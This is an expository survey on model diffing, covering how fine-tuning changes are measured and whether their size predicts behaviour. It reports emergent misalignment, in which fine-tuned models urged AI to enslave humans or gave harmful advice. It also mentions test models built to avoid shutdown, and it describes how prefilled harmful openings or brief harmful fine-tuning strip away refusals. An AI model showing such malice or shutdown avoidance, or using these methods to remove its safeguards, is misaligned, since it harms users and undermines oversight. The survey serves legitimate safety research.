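# Size of a fine-tuning change as a guide to its behavioural importance

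## Measuring the size of a fine-tuning change and its effect on behaviour

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned a more general task. The developer of a language model first trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then trains it again on far less data so that it follows instructions, writes better code or refuses dangerous requests. This second round changes the model's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, and so changes what the model writes. Researchers compare the model before and after a round of fine-tuning to learn what that round did. They call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show software engineers which lines of a file have changed.

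A model diff, which compares two models, can return more differences than anyone has time to read. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) warns that one comparison can surface thousands of features, the units into which researchers break down a model's internal state, and that perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to meaningful risks. The underlying paper, Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), used a dictionary of 131,072 features to compare a Llama model from Meta with a Qwen model from Alibaba. The list can also be long when a model is compared with its own fine-tuned version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues obtained 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat-tuned version of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, though many were artefacts of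 the method. A person can review only a handful of features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which tests a diffing method on ten fine-tuned models, takes the top three candidates from each.

The usual way to shorten a list of fine-tuning changes is to sort it by size and read from the top. That works if the largest changes are also the ones that alter how the model behaves, and researchers have found cases where they are and cases where they aren't. Part of the difficulty is that researchers define "size" in several ways, and a change can be large by one definition and small by another.

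### Where a change shows up

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. It uses matrices of weights to compute each layer's vectors from those of the layer before. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. The same sentence then produces a somewhat different activation vector, h′ instead of h, and different probabilities for the next token. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the weights, the activations or the outputs, using different measures for each.

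Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can act. A rank-one change depends only on the incoming vector's component along one direction, and it changes the outgoing vector along only one direction.

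### Size in the weights

Any matrix splits into components, ordered by strength, each with one input direction and one output direction. The strength of each component is its singular value, σ. Most measures of a weight change are calculated from these singular values.

The Frobenius norm of ΔW is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. It is what people usually mean by the overall size of a weight change. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) states that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

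Weight matrices differ in scale, so the raw norm of an update is hard to interpret without a reference value. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, divides the Frobenius norm of ΔW by that of the original weights and calls the result the relative weight change. Altaf (2026) reports in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that the update was between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights in seven pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models. In the open model OLMo 2 1B, nearly all the change came from the first stage of post-training, supervised training on example answers, which moved the weights by 9.8%. The later stages, which used preference data and reinforcement learning, each moved them by less than half a percent.

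Changes this small are hard to measure accurately because developers usually store released models at low numerical precision. In OLMo, 39% of the entries in the preference-training update and 52% in the reinforcement-learning update are exactly zero. Rounding may have erased real changes in those entries, and it also adds spurious ones.

Rank counts directions and ignores their strength. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, gives a softer count in which weak directions barely register. Three invented weight changes show how far the measures can diverge:

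| Singular values of ΔW | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| a thousand of 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| one of 10 and a thousand of 0.1 | 10.5 | 10 | 1,001 | 1.1 |

The rank-one change in the top row has three times the norm of the rank-1,000 change below it. A rank-one adapter needs few parameters, but its norm can be large. Multiplying the adapter by ten raises its norm tenfold without changing its rank or parameter count. People often confuse these quantities when they call a rank-one adapter a "small" change.

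Real updates resemble the bottom row. Altaf fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions and counted the update's singular values above 1% of the largest. The update had 97% of the maximum rank by this count, close to the 99.6% for random noise. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for noise. A researcher who reports only the count will conclude, as Altaf first did, that fine-tuning spreads its changes thinly across all directions.

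An update's spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its stable rank. If two updates have the same Frobenius norm, the one with the lower stable rank therefore has the larger spectral norm. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) uses this formula to convert between the norms because its error bound depends on the spectral norm, while practitioners often report the Frobenius norm.

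### Size in the activations and the outputs

The simplest measure of a change in activations is the length of the difference h′ − h. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) divides this by the length of h, because a push of the same nominal size causes very different relative changes in different layers and models.

Some researchers instead report the cosine similarity of h and h′, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. This measure can make a sizeable change look like almost none. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and found a similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are about 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

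An activation vector comes without labels, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction (its decoder vector) and an activation on each token, which is usually zero. Researchers work out what a latent represents from the texts on which it is most active. When Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE, the similarity between the two sets of latents fell as low as 0.557, near the end of the network in a copy trained on logical inference. A latent stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a modest shift in the underlying vector can switch it on or off. This may partly explain why the latents differed more than the activations did. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's latents a great deal while barely changing its activations.

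Latents offer three further measures:

- **Change in mean activation.** Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 prompts, averaged each latent's activation in both versions, subtracted, and sorted the latents by how much they had risen. From 2.1 million latents they kept 1,000 for closer study.
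- **Firing frequency.** This is the share of tokens on which a latent is active at all. It feeds into the mean: a latent that reaches 50 on one token in ten thousand averages 0.005, while one that reaches only 1 on every tenth token averages 0.1.
- **Decoder-norm ratio.** This measure needs a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once and that gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each model. The ratio compares the lengths of the two vectors, and a lopsided result suggests that the latent belongs mainly to one model.

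None of the three depends only on the models, because the dictionary is itself trained. In the work that introduced crosscoders for model comparison, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. A dictionary with few latents relative to the number of underlying factors can produce some of this gap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy test in which the factors were known. The gap appeared with 700 factors and 1,024 latents, and vanished with 450 factors and 4,096 latents.

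The standard measure of change in a model's outputs is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. This is the sum over all tokens x of p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the original model's probability for token x and q(x) is the fine-tuned model's. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, use it to measure how much a disturbance inside a model affects its output.

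KL divergence is a more direct measure of behavioural change than any norm, but it only measures how much the output probabilities change. Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps the two figures. The divergence at that token is about 1.76 nats. If the two words are instead "Sure" and "Sorry", the divergence is the same, but the model has gone from usually helping to usually refusing.

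### Behavioural importance

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues made many researchers want a better measure of a fine-tuning change than its size. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, with nothing in the data marking the code as insecure. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it recommended muffins with antifreeze to a user who was tired of a husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it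 only when the question specifically asked for code.

The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. It differs from a jailbreak, which removes a model's habit of refusing. Betley's model still refused a request for a napalm recipe. The fine-tuning had changed a disposition, a tendency that shows across many topics. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later work found a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it, so the number of directions in a change is a poor guide to how far its effects reach.

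The claim that part of a fine-tuning change matters for such a behaviour is causal. To test it, researchers score the behaviour, then remove the part from the fine-tuned model, or add it to the original, and see whether the score changes. For misalignment, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses the percentage of answers to a set of open-ended questions that a second language model judges misaligned under a written rubric. Importance in this sense is always relative to a particular score. The 20% and the 5.9% above came from the same experiments with different questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad yet uneven across questions.

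Researchers usually add or remove a part by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction in the model's activations while it runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that they linked to refusals on copyright grounds. The model made a poor attempt at writing out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" when they suppressed the latent, and treated the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted when they amplified it.

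Wang and colleagues count a latent as causally relevant to misalignment if increasing it makes the original model misbehave and decreasing it makes the fine-tuned model behave. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single latents in both directions across four open-weight models. They induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and reduced the rates in misaligned models to nearly their original levels.

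Amplifying and suppressing the same latent can give conflicting results. In Llama, amplifying a latent for American exceptionalism made the model assert the superiority of the United States, while suppressing it had no notable effect. Suppression does nothing if the latent was already inactive on the prompt, and other parts of the network may produce the same behaviour. An effect in only one direction is therefore weaker evidence about what fine-tuning did.

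Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction makes its answers incoherent, which can distort its score on any behavioural test. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent.

Even with a good causal test, it is hard to know whether a diffing method has missed something in an ordinary model, because nobody knows everything there was to find. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they train to have a known behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five, including one that flatters its users and one that avoids being shut down, and pairs each with a control that lacks the behaviour. If ranking changes by size puts the planted behaviour at the top, size was a good guide to importance in that case.

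### Why length and effect can part

Let δ be a change to the model, written as one long vector of differences in weights or activations, and let S be the score for some behaviour. For small changes, calculus gives the movement of the score to second order:

ΔS ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, which records how fast the score rises per unit of movement in each direction. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how those rates themselves change along the way. To see where size comes in, write δ as a length ℓ times a direction u of length one:

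ΔS ≈ ℓ (g·u) + ½ ℓ² (uᵀHu)

The norm supplies ℓ. The quantities in brackets depend only on direction, and the norm carries no information about them.

Sorting changes by norm is therefore certain to give the right order only if the behaviour is equally sensitive in all directions. This condition fails wherever the gradient g is not zero, since a step at right angles to g leaves the first term at zero however long the step is. Where the gradient is zero, as it is at an optimum, the effect of a step depends on H. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) spell out this case in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*. If H stretches every direction under consideration by the same factor λ, the effect is ½λℓ² and the longer change always has the larger effect. If H has two different eigenvalues, two steps of equal length along the corresponding eigenvectors have different effects.

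The largest component of a fine-tuning change can affect behaviour less than a much smaller one. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model 10 units along a direction that governs style and 0.3 units along an orthogonal direction that governs a disposition such as malice. Suppose also that a score for harmful answers rises linearly, by 0.01 per unit along the style direction and by 2 per unit along the disposition direction. The style change makes up 99.9% of the squared norm of the whole change (100 out of 100.09), but it raises the score by only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while the disposition change raises it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A researcher who keeps only the largest component therefore keeps a seventh of the effect on the score.

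The style change is 33 times as long as the disposition change, but the score is 200 times as sensitive to disposition, so the disposition change matters more. If the score had been only 20 times as sensitive to disposition, the style change would have mattered more and sorting by size would have worked. How well size works as a guide on real models therefore depends on whether sensitivity varies more between directions than length does.

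*Second order derivatives for network pruning*, by Hassibi and Stork, argued in the early 1990s that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it can be deleted from a trained network. Deleting the smallest weights assumes that the Hessian has equal curvature in all directions, and every Hessian they examined was far from that. In a nine-weight network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on, deleting the smallest weight left a network that could not relearn the function. Their criterion, which divides a weight's squared size by a term from the inverse Hessian, selected a different weight. After that weight was deleted and the others were adjusted, the network made no errors.

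Language models are also much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) analysed the Hessian of GPT-2 Medium, which has several hundred million weights, and found that 34 directions held 94.5% of its spectral energy. That Hessian describes the model's prediction loss, so it is only indirect evidence about behaviour.

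Lee and Heimersheim instead perturbed the activations of GPT-2 small by a fixed length along different directions and measured the KL divergence at the output. Every set of SAE latents they tried changed the output more than arbitrary random directions did. Compared with a fairer baseline of random directions with the same statistical spread as real activations, some sets had more effect and some had less. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reached a similar result using gradients. From about the fourth layer onward, outputs are more sensitive along differences between real activations than along random directions.

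Altaf's test on weights gives the starkest result. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solves 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the instruction-tuned version solves 64.5%. Altaf replaced the post-training update, matrix by matrix, with random noise of the same Frobenius norm, and accuracy fell to between 4% and 5%. Another version kept the update's singular values and randomised only the directions, so its Frobenius norm, spectral norm, rank and stable rank all matched the original, but it scored only 5.8%. The five-point gain from base to instruction-tuned model is hard to interpret because the two answered under different prompt formats, but the fall of more than fifty points was measured under identical prompts.

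Here the random changes did the damage, whereas in GPT-2 arbitrary random pushes had the smaller effect. Meaningful directions therefore do not always have the larger effect per unit of length. Which kind does depends on what one measures, and training had selected the real update for its effect on answers.

Edits to vectors of similar length can also differ in effect, depending on whether the edits target a concept. *DV-Lens* (2026) intervened on selected columns of weight matrices and repeated each intervention on control columns of nearly equal norm. The average success rate was 30.8% for the selected columns and 3.1% for the controls, although the controls came from a single random draw.

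The second-order formula explains why size can mislead, but it has worked less well as a practical replacement for size. David and colleagues, who also used compressed adapters to show that weight changes of similar size can differ in effect, tried to use the formula to predict how far an adapter could be compressed before it lost its trained behaviour. The second-order term added no ranking power, and under the heaviest compression the predicted damage had both the wrong sign and the wrong magnitude. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes and compression errors are often too large for an approximation built on small steps. Lee and Heimersheim found a similar pattern when they shifted GPT-2's activations along the directions of its SAE's reconstruction errors. The output barely changed at first, then changed steadily more as the shift grew. Sensitivity measured with a very small change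 can therefore understate the effect of a full-sized change in the same direction.

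## Chat tuning: large shifts in wording and tone

A base model, trained only to predict the next token, just continues text. Given a question, it may repeat the question or add more. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and human preferences, after which its outputs include greetings, lists, apologies and warnings. These changes in style are the easiest to see. In 2023 some researchers argued that chat tuning changes little else. If they are right, sorting output changes by size will mostly turn up changes of tone.

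### Counting shifted tokens

The argument is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It rested at first on indirect evidence, a model called LIMA that became a good assistant after training on only 1,000 examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing chat models with their base models token by token:

1. Give the chat model a question and let it write a whole answer, taking the most probable token each time.
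2. At each position in that answer, give the base model the question and everything the chat model wrote before that position.
3. Rank all possible next tokens by the base model's probabilities, and find the rank of the token the chat model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or worse.

With Llama-2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 questions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The paper reports a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, when it compares three pairs: Llama-2 with Llama-2-Chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Llama-2-Chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised training on example answers.

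The shifted tokens were mostly words that shape an answer, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember". Words of caution and refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. Words that carried facts mostly did not shift. In an answer whose key word was "Chihuahua", the base model's first choice matched the chat model's for that word and for most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The two models also became more alike as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked, on average, higher than fifth in the base model's list.

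Lin and colleagues then tested base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B without tuning, giving them only a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style. The base models matched or surpassed their tuned versions on the team's own test set.

The token count supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis makes. In this test, the base model predicts each next token of an answer written by the chat model, so the count measures how often the two models agree when both are given the chat model's text. It provides little evidence of what the base model would have written on its own.

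Ranks also leave out how probable each token is. Suppose the base model gives its favourite token a probability of 30% and the chat model raises that to 99%. The position counts as unshifted, although the KL divergence there is at least 2.6 nats. Such changes are probably common, since *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) reports that alignment tuning sharply concentrates probability early in an answer. A position can also count as shifted when the chat model's choice was already likely under the base model. If the base model gives four tokens almost equal chances, a switch from the first to the fourth counts as a shift, though the base model would have picked the fourth nearly as often.

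### What a few tokens can do

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) describes an intervention based on this count. A large base model writes the answer until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method relies on the base model's top token having a low probability at the positions that chat tuning shifts. When Llama-2 70B answered school mathematics problems, its top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, and these included more than 80% of the shifted ones.

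The small model contributed about a tenth of the tokens. The table gives average scores, in percent, on eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge:

| Family (large model, small model) | Large base model | Small chat model | Large base model, nudged | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

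Some of the gain probably comes from getting the base model to answer at all, since a score of 12.4% for a 27-billion-parameter model looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a lack of knowledge. But inserting words that most readers would class as tone also changed how the models reasoned. In one problem, 43 students tried out for a basketball team, 26 got called back, and the model had to work out how many missed the cut. Llama-2 70B alone answered 21. With nudging, the answer began "Sure, I'd" and continued with "So, let's", after which the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

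### Repetitions on reasoning models

The models in these experiments are old, and developers now train models heavily on reasoning. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, repeated the token count on models they trained to solve story problems built from programming contests. They started from instruction-tuned models, so their figures describe the effect of reasoning training, not chat tuning. They trained one version on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

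Supervised fine-tuning shifted 5.5% of positions and reinforcement learning only 0.2%, yet reinforcement learning often brought the larger gain. Qwen3-4B's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 65.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 69.0% with reinforcement learning. But a DeepSeek model gained slightly more in general reasoning from supervised fine-tuning. The two runs also differed in more than their method, since the supervised run used a higher learning rate and the reinforcement learning run included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which by itself keeps shifts small.

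Zhang and colleagues also interpreted the two lists of shifted words as different in kind. They took the supervised model's list, which included "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid", to reflect the surface style of the training data. They took the other list, which included "count", "sum" and "configuration", to reflect reasoning. This evidence is weak, because "algorithm" could be a reasoning word as easily as "configuration".

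The size of the shifted share does not show what a model has learned either. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same count to continual pretraining, in which a model goes on learning from ordinary text, usually to gain knowledge of a new field. Its two figures for full continual pretraining fall in the same range as those for chat tuning:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning, Llama-2 7B (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
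| Supervised reasoning training (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Continual pretraining, first case (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continual pretraining, second case (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used a measure of probability instead of ranks to compare Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models' predictions from their midpoint and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. On answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, a less constrained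 recipe. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed predictions at many more positions, throughout the answer.

The team then tested whether the few divergent positions mattered. They generated text with the base model, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse, generating text with the trained model and taking the next token from the base model at the divergent positions.

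| Trained model, 2024 problems | Accuracy before swapping | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | above 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model | 25.5% | 29 (5%) | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | above 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model | 44.8% | 173 (10.1%) | below 8.5% |

Some recovery was certain in advance, because a mixture that switches wherever the two models differ is almost the same as the trained model. The surprising findings are that recovery took so few tokens and that accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew.

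Here the largest changes in the output probabilities did matter for behaviour, but the rank method would have missed most of them. Where divergence was high, the trained model's most likely token was also the base model's most likely token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Lin and colleagues would have classed those positions as unshifted or marginal. A reader could not have picked out the important tokens by eye either, because most of the swapped words looked sensible and often interchangeable. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at divergent positions.

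### A hidden assumption about the user

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, researchers can score the same thing the training rewarded, but they usually have no such score when comparing two general-purpose chat models. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ranked tokens by the KL divergence between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They divided the divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies, so that positions where both models' predictions were merely uncertain would score low. They then sampled twenty short continuations from each model at the top-ranked positions. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as one or two dollar signs around a formula, or a heading in place of bold type.

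The main experiment compared two other methods, which need only the text that the models write. Both start from the answers of two models to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

- **The language-model method** asks a third model to list the differences between each pair of answers. It then clusters similar differences and summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".
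- **The autoencoder method** passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder. It counts in how many answers each latent fires, keeps the latents with the largest difference in that count, and turns them into hypotheses.

Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts with a language model as judge. They define frequency as the share of prompts on which a described behaviour appears, and accuracy as how often the hypothesis points to the right model in those cases.

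One test model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, without stating this. Neither method detected the assumption, but both found that the model had got worse at answering. The language-model method's hypothesis that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed had an accuracy of 97.3% and a frequency of 83.0%. Both methods also found repetition in the answers, and the language-model method found invented facts. These changes were real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning.

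The team then checked why both methods had failed. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model did assume a female user on questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave much opportunity for that assumption. The team sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts from each model, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user. The models did not differ significantly, and the original model's rate was, if anything, higher. A larger search, which found 513 suitable prompts among 19,855, gave the same result. The judges were also unreliable. One classed the phrase "especially for women" in packing advice as an assumption in one answer and as neutral in a nearly identical one.

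The outputs on these prompts contained almost no trace of the assumption, so a better ranking of the changes could not have found it. The style changes hid it by giving the researchers a full list of accurate findings, with nothing to suggest that the most important one was missing. Kempf and colleagues suggest using prompts chosen to bring out a suspected behaviour, but this helps only researchers who already suspect one.

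In a second test model, a Qwen model that the team fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the behaviour did appear, but rarely. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but the language-model method's hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of only 3.4%. The same method's hypothesis about shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, and the average answer had indeed fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

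Earlier work scored each hypothesis as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Brevity scores 0.73, about 21 times the 0.034 for harmful advice. The exact gap depends on how a method words its hypothesis, since the autoencoder method's broader description of bad advice applied to 17.2% of prompts.

### Opening words that decide a refusal

Refusals are harder to dismiss as style than most changes in wording. Lin and colleagues counted safety disclaimers as stylistic tokens, along with discourse markers like "However". But an answer that begins "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, and refusing is a disposition rather than a style.

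Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly through the opening words of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the probability of the whole answer to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token, even if the model would be certain to continue the harmful answer once it had begun.

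Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model writes, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuations that would lower its reward.

The evidence comes from two old models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, and 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies to them with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The KL divergence between the base and chat models on harmful answers was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

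Qi and colleagues then chose the opening words of the models' answers. The base Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the base Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The chat version of Llama-2 gave no harmful answers on its own, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

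Changes to the opening tokens also explain much of how fine-tuning removes safety. When the team trained the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The team then repeated the attack with a training objective that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence that the largest output change was the one that mattered, because preventing it preserved the safe behaviour. The constraint reduced performance only slightly on most harmless tasks, though Llama-2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% after training on school mathematics.

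Shallowness results from how developers train models, and they can change it. Qi and colleagues trained the same chat model on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens. The attack that supplies five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. A different attack, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

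*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the request and then writes a token recording its decision to refuse or help. The outputs of its safety-trained and untrained versions diverge throughout the assessment, but here too they differ most near the decision token, and the difference fades afterwards.

Other work finds that refusal involves more than its opening phrase. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal state there. This state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing harmful text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but does not establish that post-training changes only style or that safety as a whole is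 a filter added on top.

### Separating tone from disposition

Whether a phrase belongs to tone or to disposition depends on how it affects the rest of the answer, not on how it looks. A researcher can test this by fixing the phrase and scoring what follows. If a model gives the same advice with and without "Great question!", the phrase is tone. "I apologize, but I cannot" is also a stock phrase, but it changes whether a base model helps with a crime. This test can often distinguish tone from disposition in the outputs, although the result holds only for the behaviour being scored. For example, replacing "Sure" with "So, let's" doesn't make an answer more polite, but it does change a model's arithmetic.

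The test has limits even for refusal. With forty harmful tokens fixed in the answer, 43% of the Llama-2 chat model's answers were still not harmful. A deeper disposition to refuse may explain some of these, but perhaps not all, since the base model, which had no safety training, also failed to give a harmful answer to 31% of the requests. Fixing words in an answer also reveals nothing about a disposition that the prompts never bring out, such as assuming that the user is a woman. A researcher with access to the model's activations might still detect it, but style and persona can be hard to separate in the activations too, because their directions can overlap.

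## Emergent misalignment from one or a few directions

A single rank-one adapter or steering vector can cause emergent misalignment. The behaviour may therefore depend on only a few of the thousands of directions in a model's activations, and changes along them could be a small part of the total change from fine-tuning.

### What a rank-one adapter does

A rank-one adapter adds ΔW = b aᵀ to a weight matrix W, where a and b are two trained vectors. For an incoming vector x, the output becomes:

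Wx + b (a·x)

The number a·x measures how far x points along a, and it sets how much of b the adapter adds. If a·x is about the same on every token, the adapter adds nearly the same vector at each one, as steering does.

Several experiments use Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and activation vectors of 5,120 numbers. A square matrix that maps one such vector to another has 5,120 × 5,120 entries, about 26.2 million. A rank-one adapter for that matrix has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 parameters, or one for every 2,560 entries. The adapter's parameter count is less than a millionth of the model's 14 billion weights.

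An update with few parameters can still have a large norm. The norm of b aᵀ is the length of a times the length of b, and adapters also scale b aᵀ by a fixed multiplier, usually a constant α divided by the rank. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with α = 256, so the update was 256 b aᵀ. They also trained a rank-32 adapter with α = 64, which gives a multiplier of 2 under the usual convention. With a multiplier of 256, a small change in a or b changes the weights a lot, although the update's norm can still be small if training keeps a and b short.

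The training data were 6,000 financial questions with risky answers. During training, the team tested the model on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each. With either adapter, the share of misaligned answers rose sharply once training on the risky answers began.

### Less misalignment from a larger change

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared adapters of several ranks with full fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained every version on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code and sampled 800 answers to the same kind of harmless questions. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

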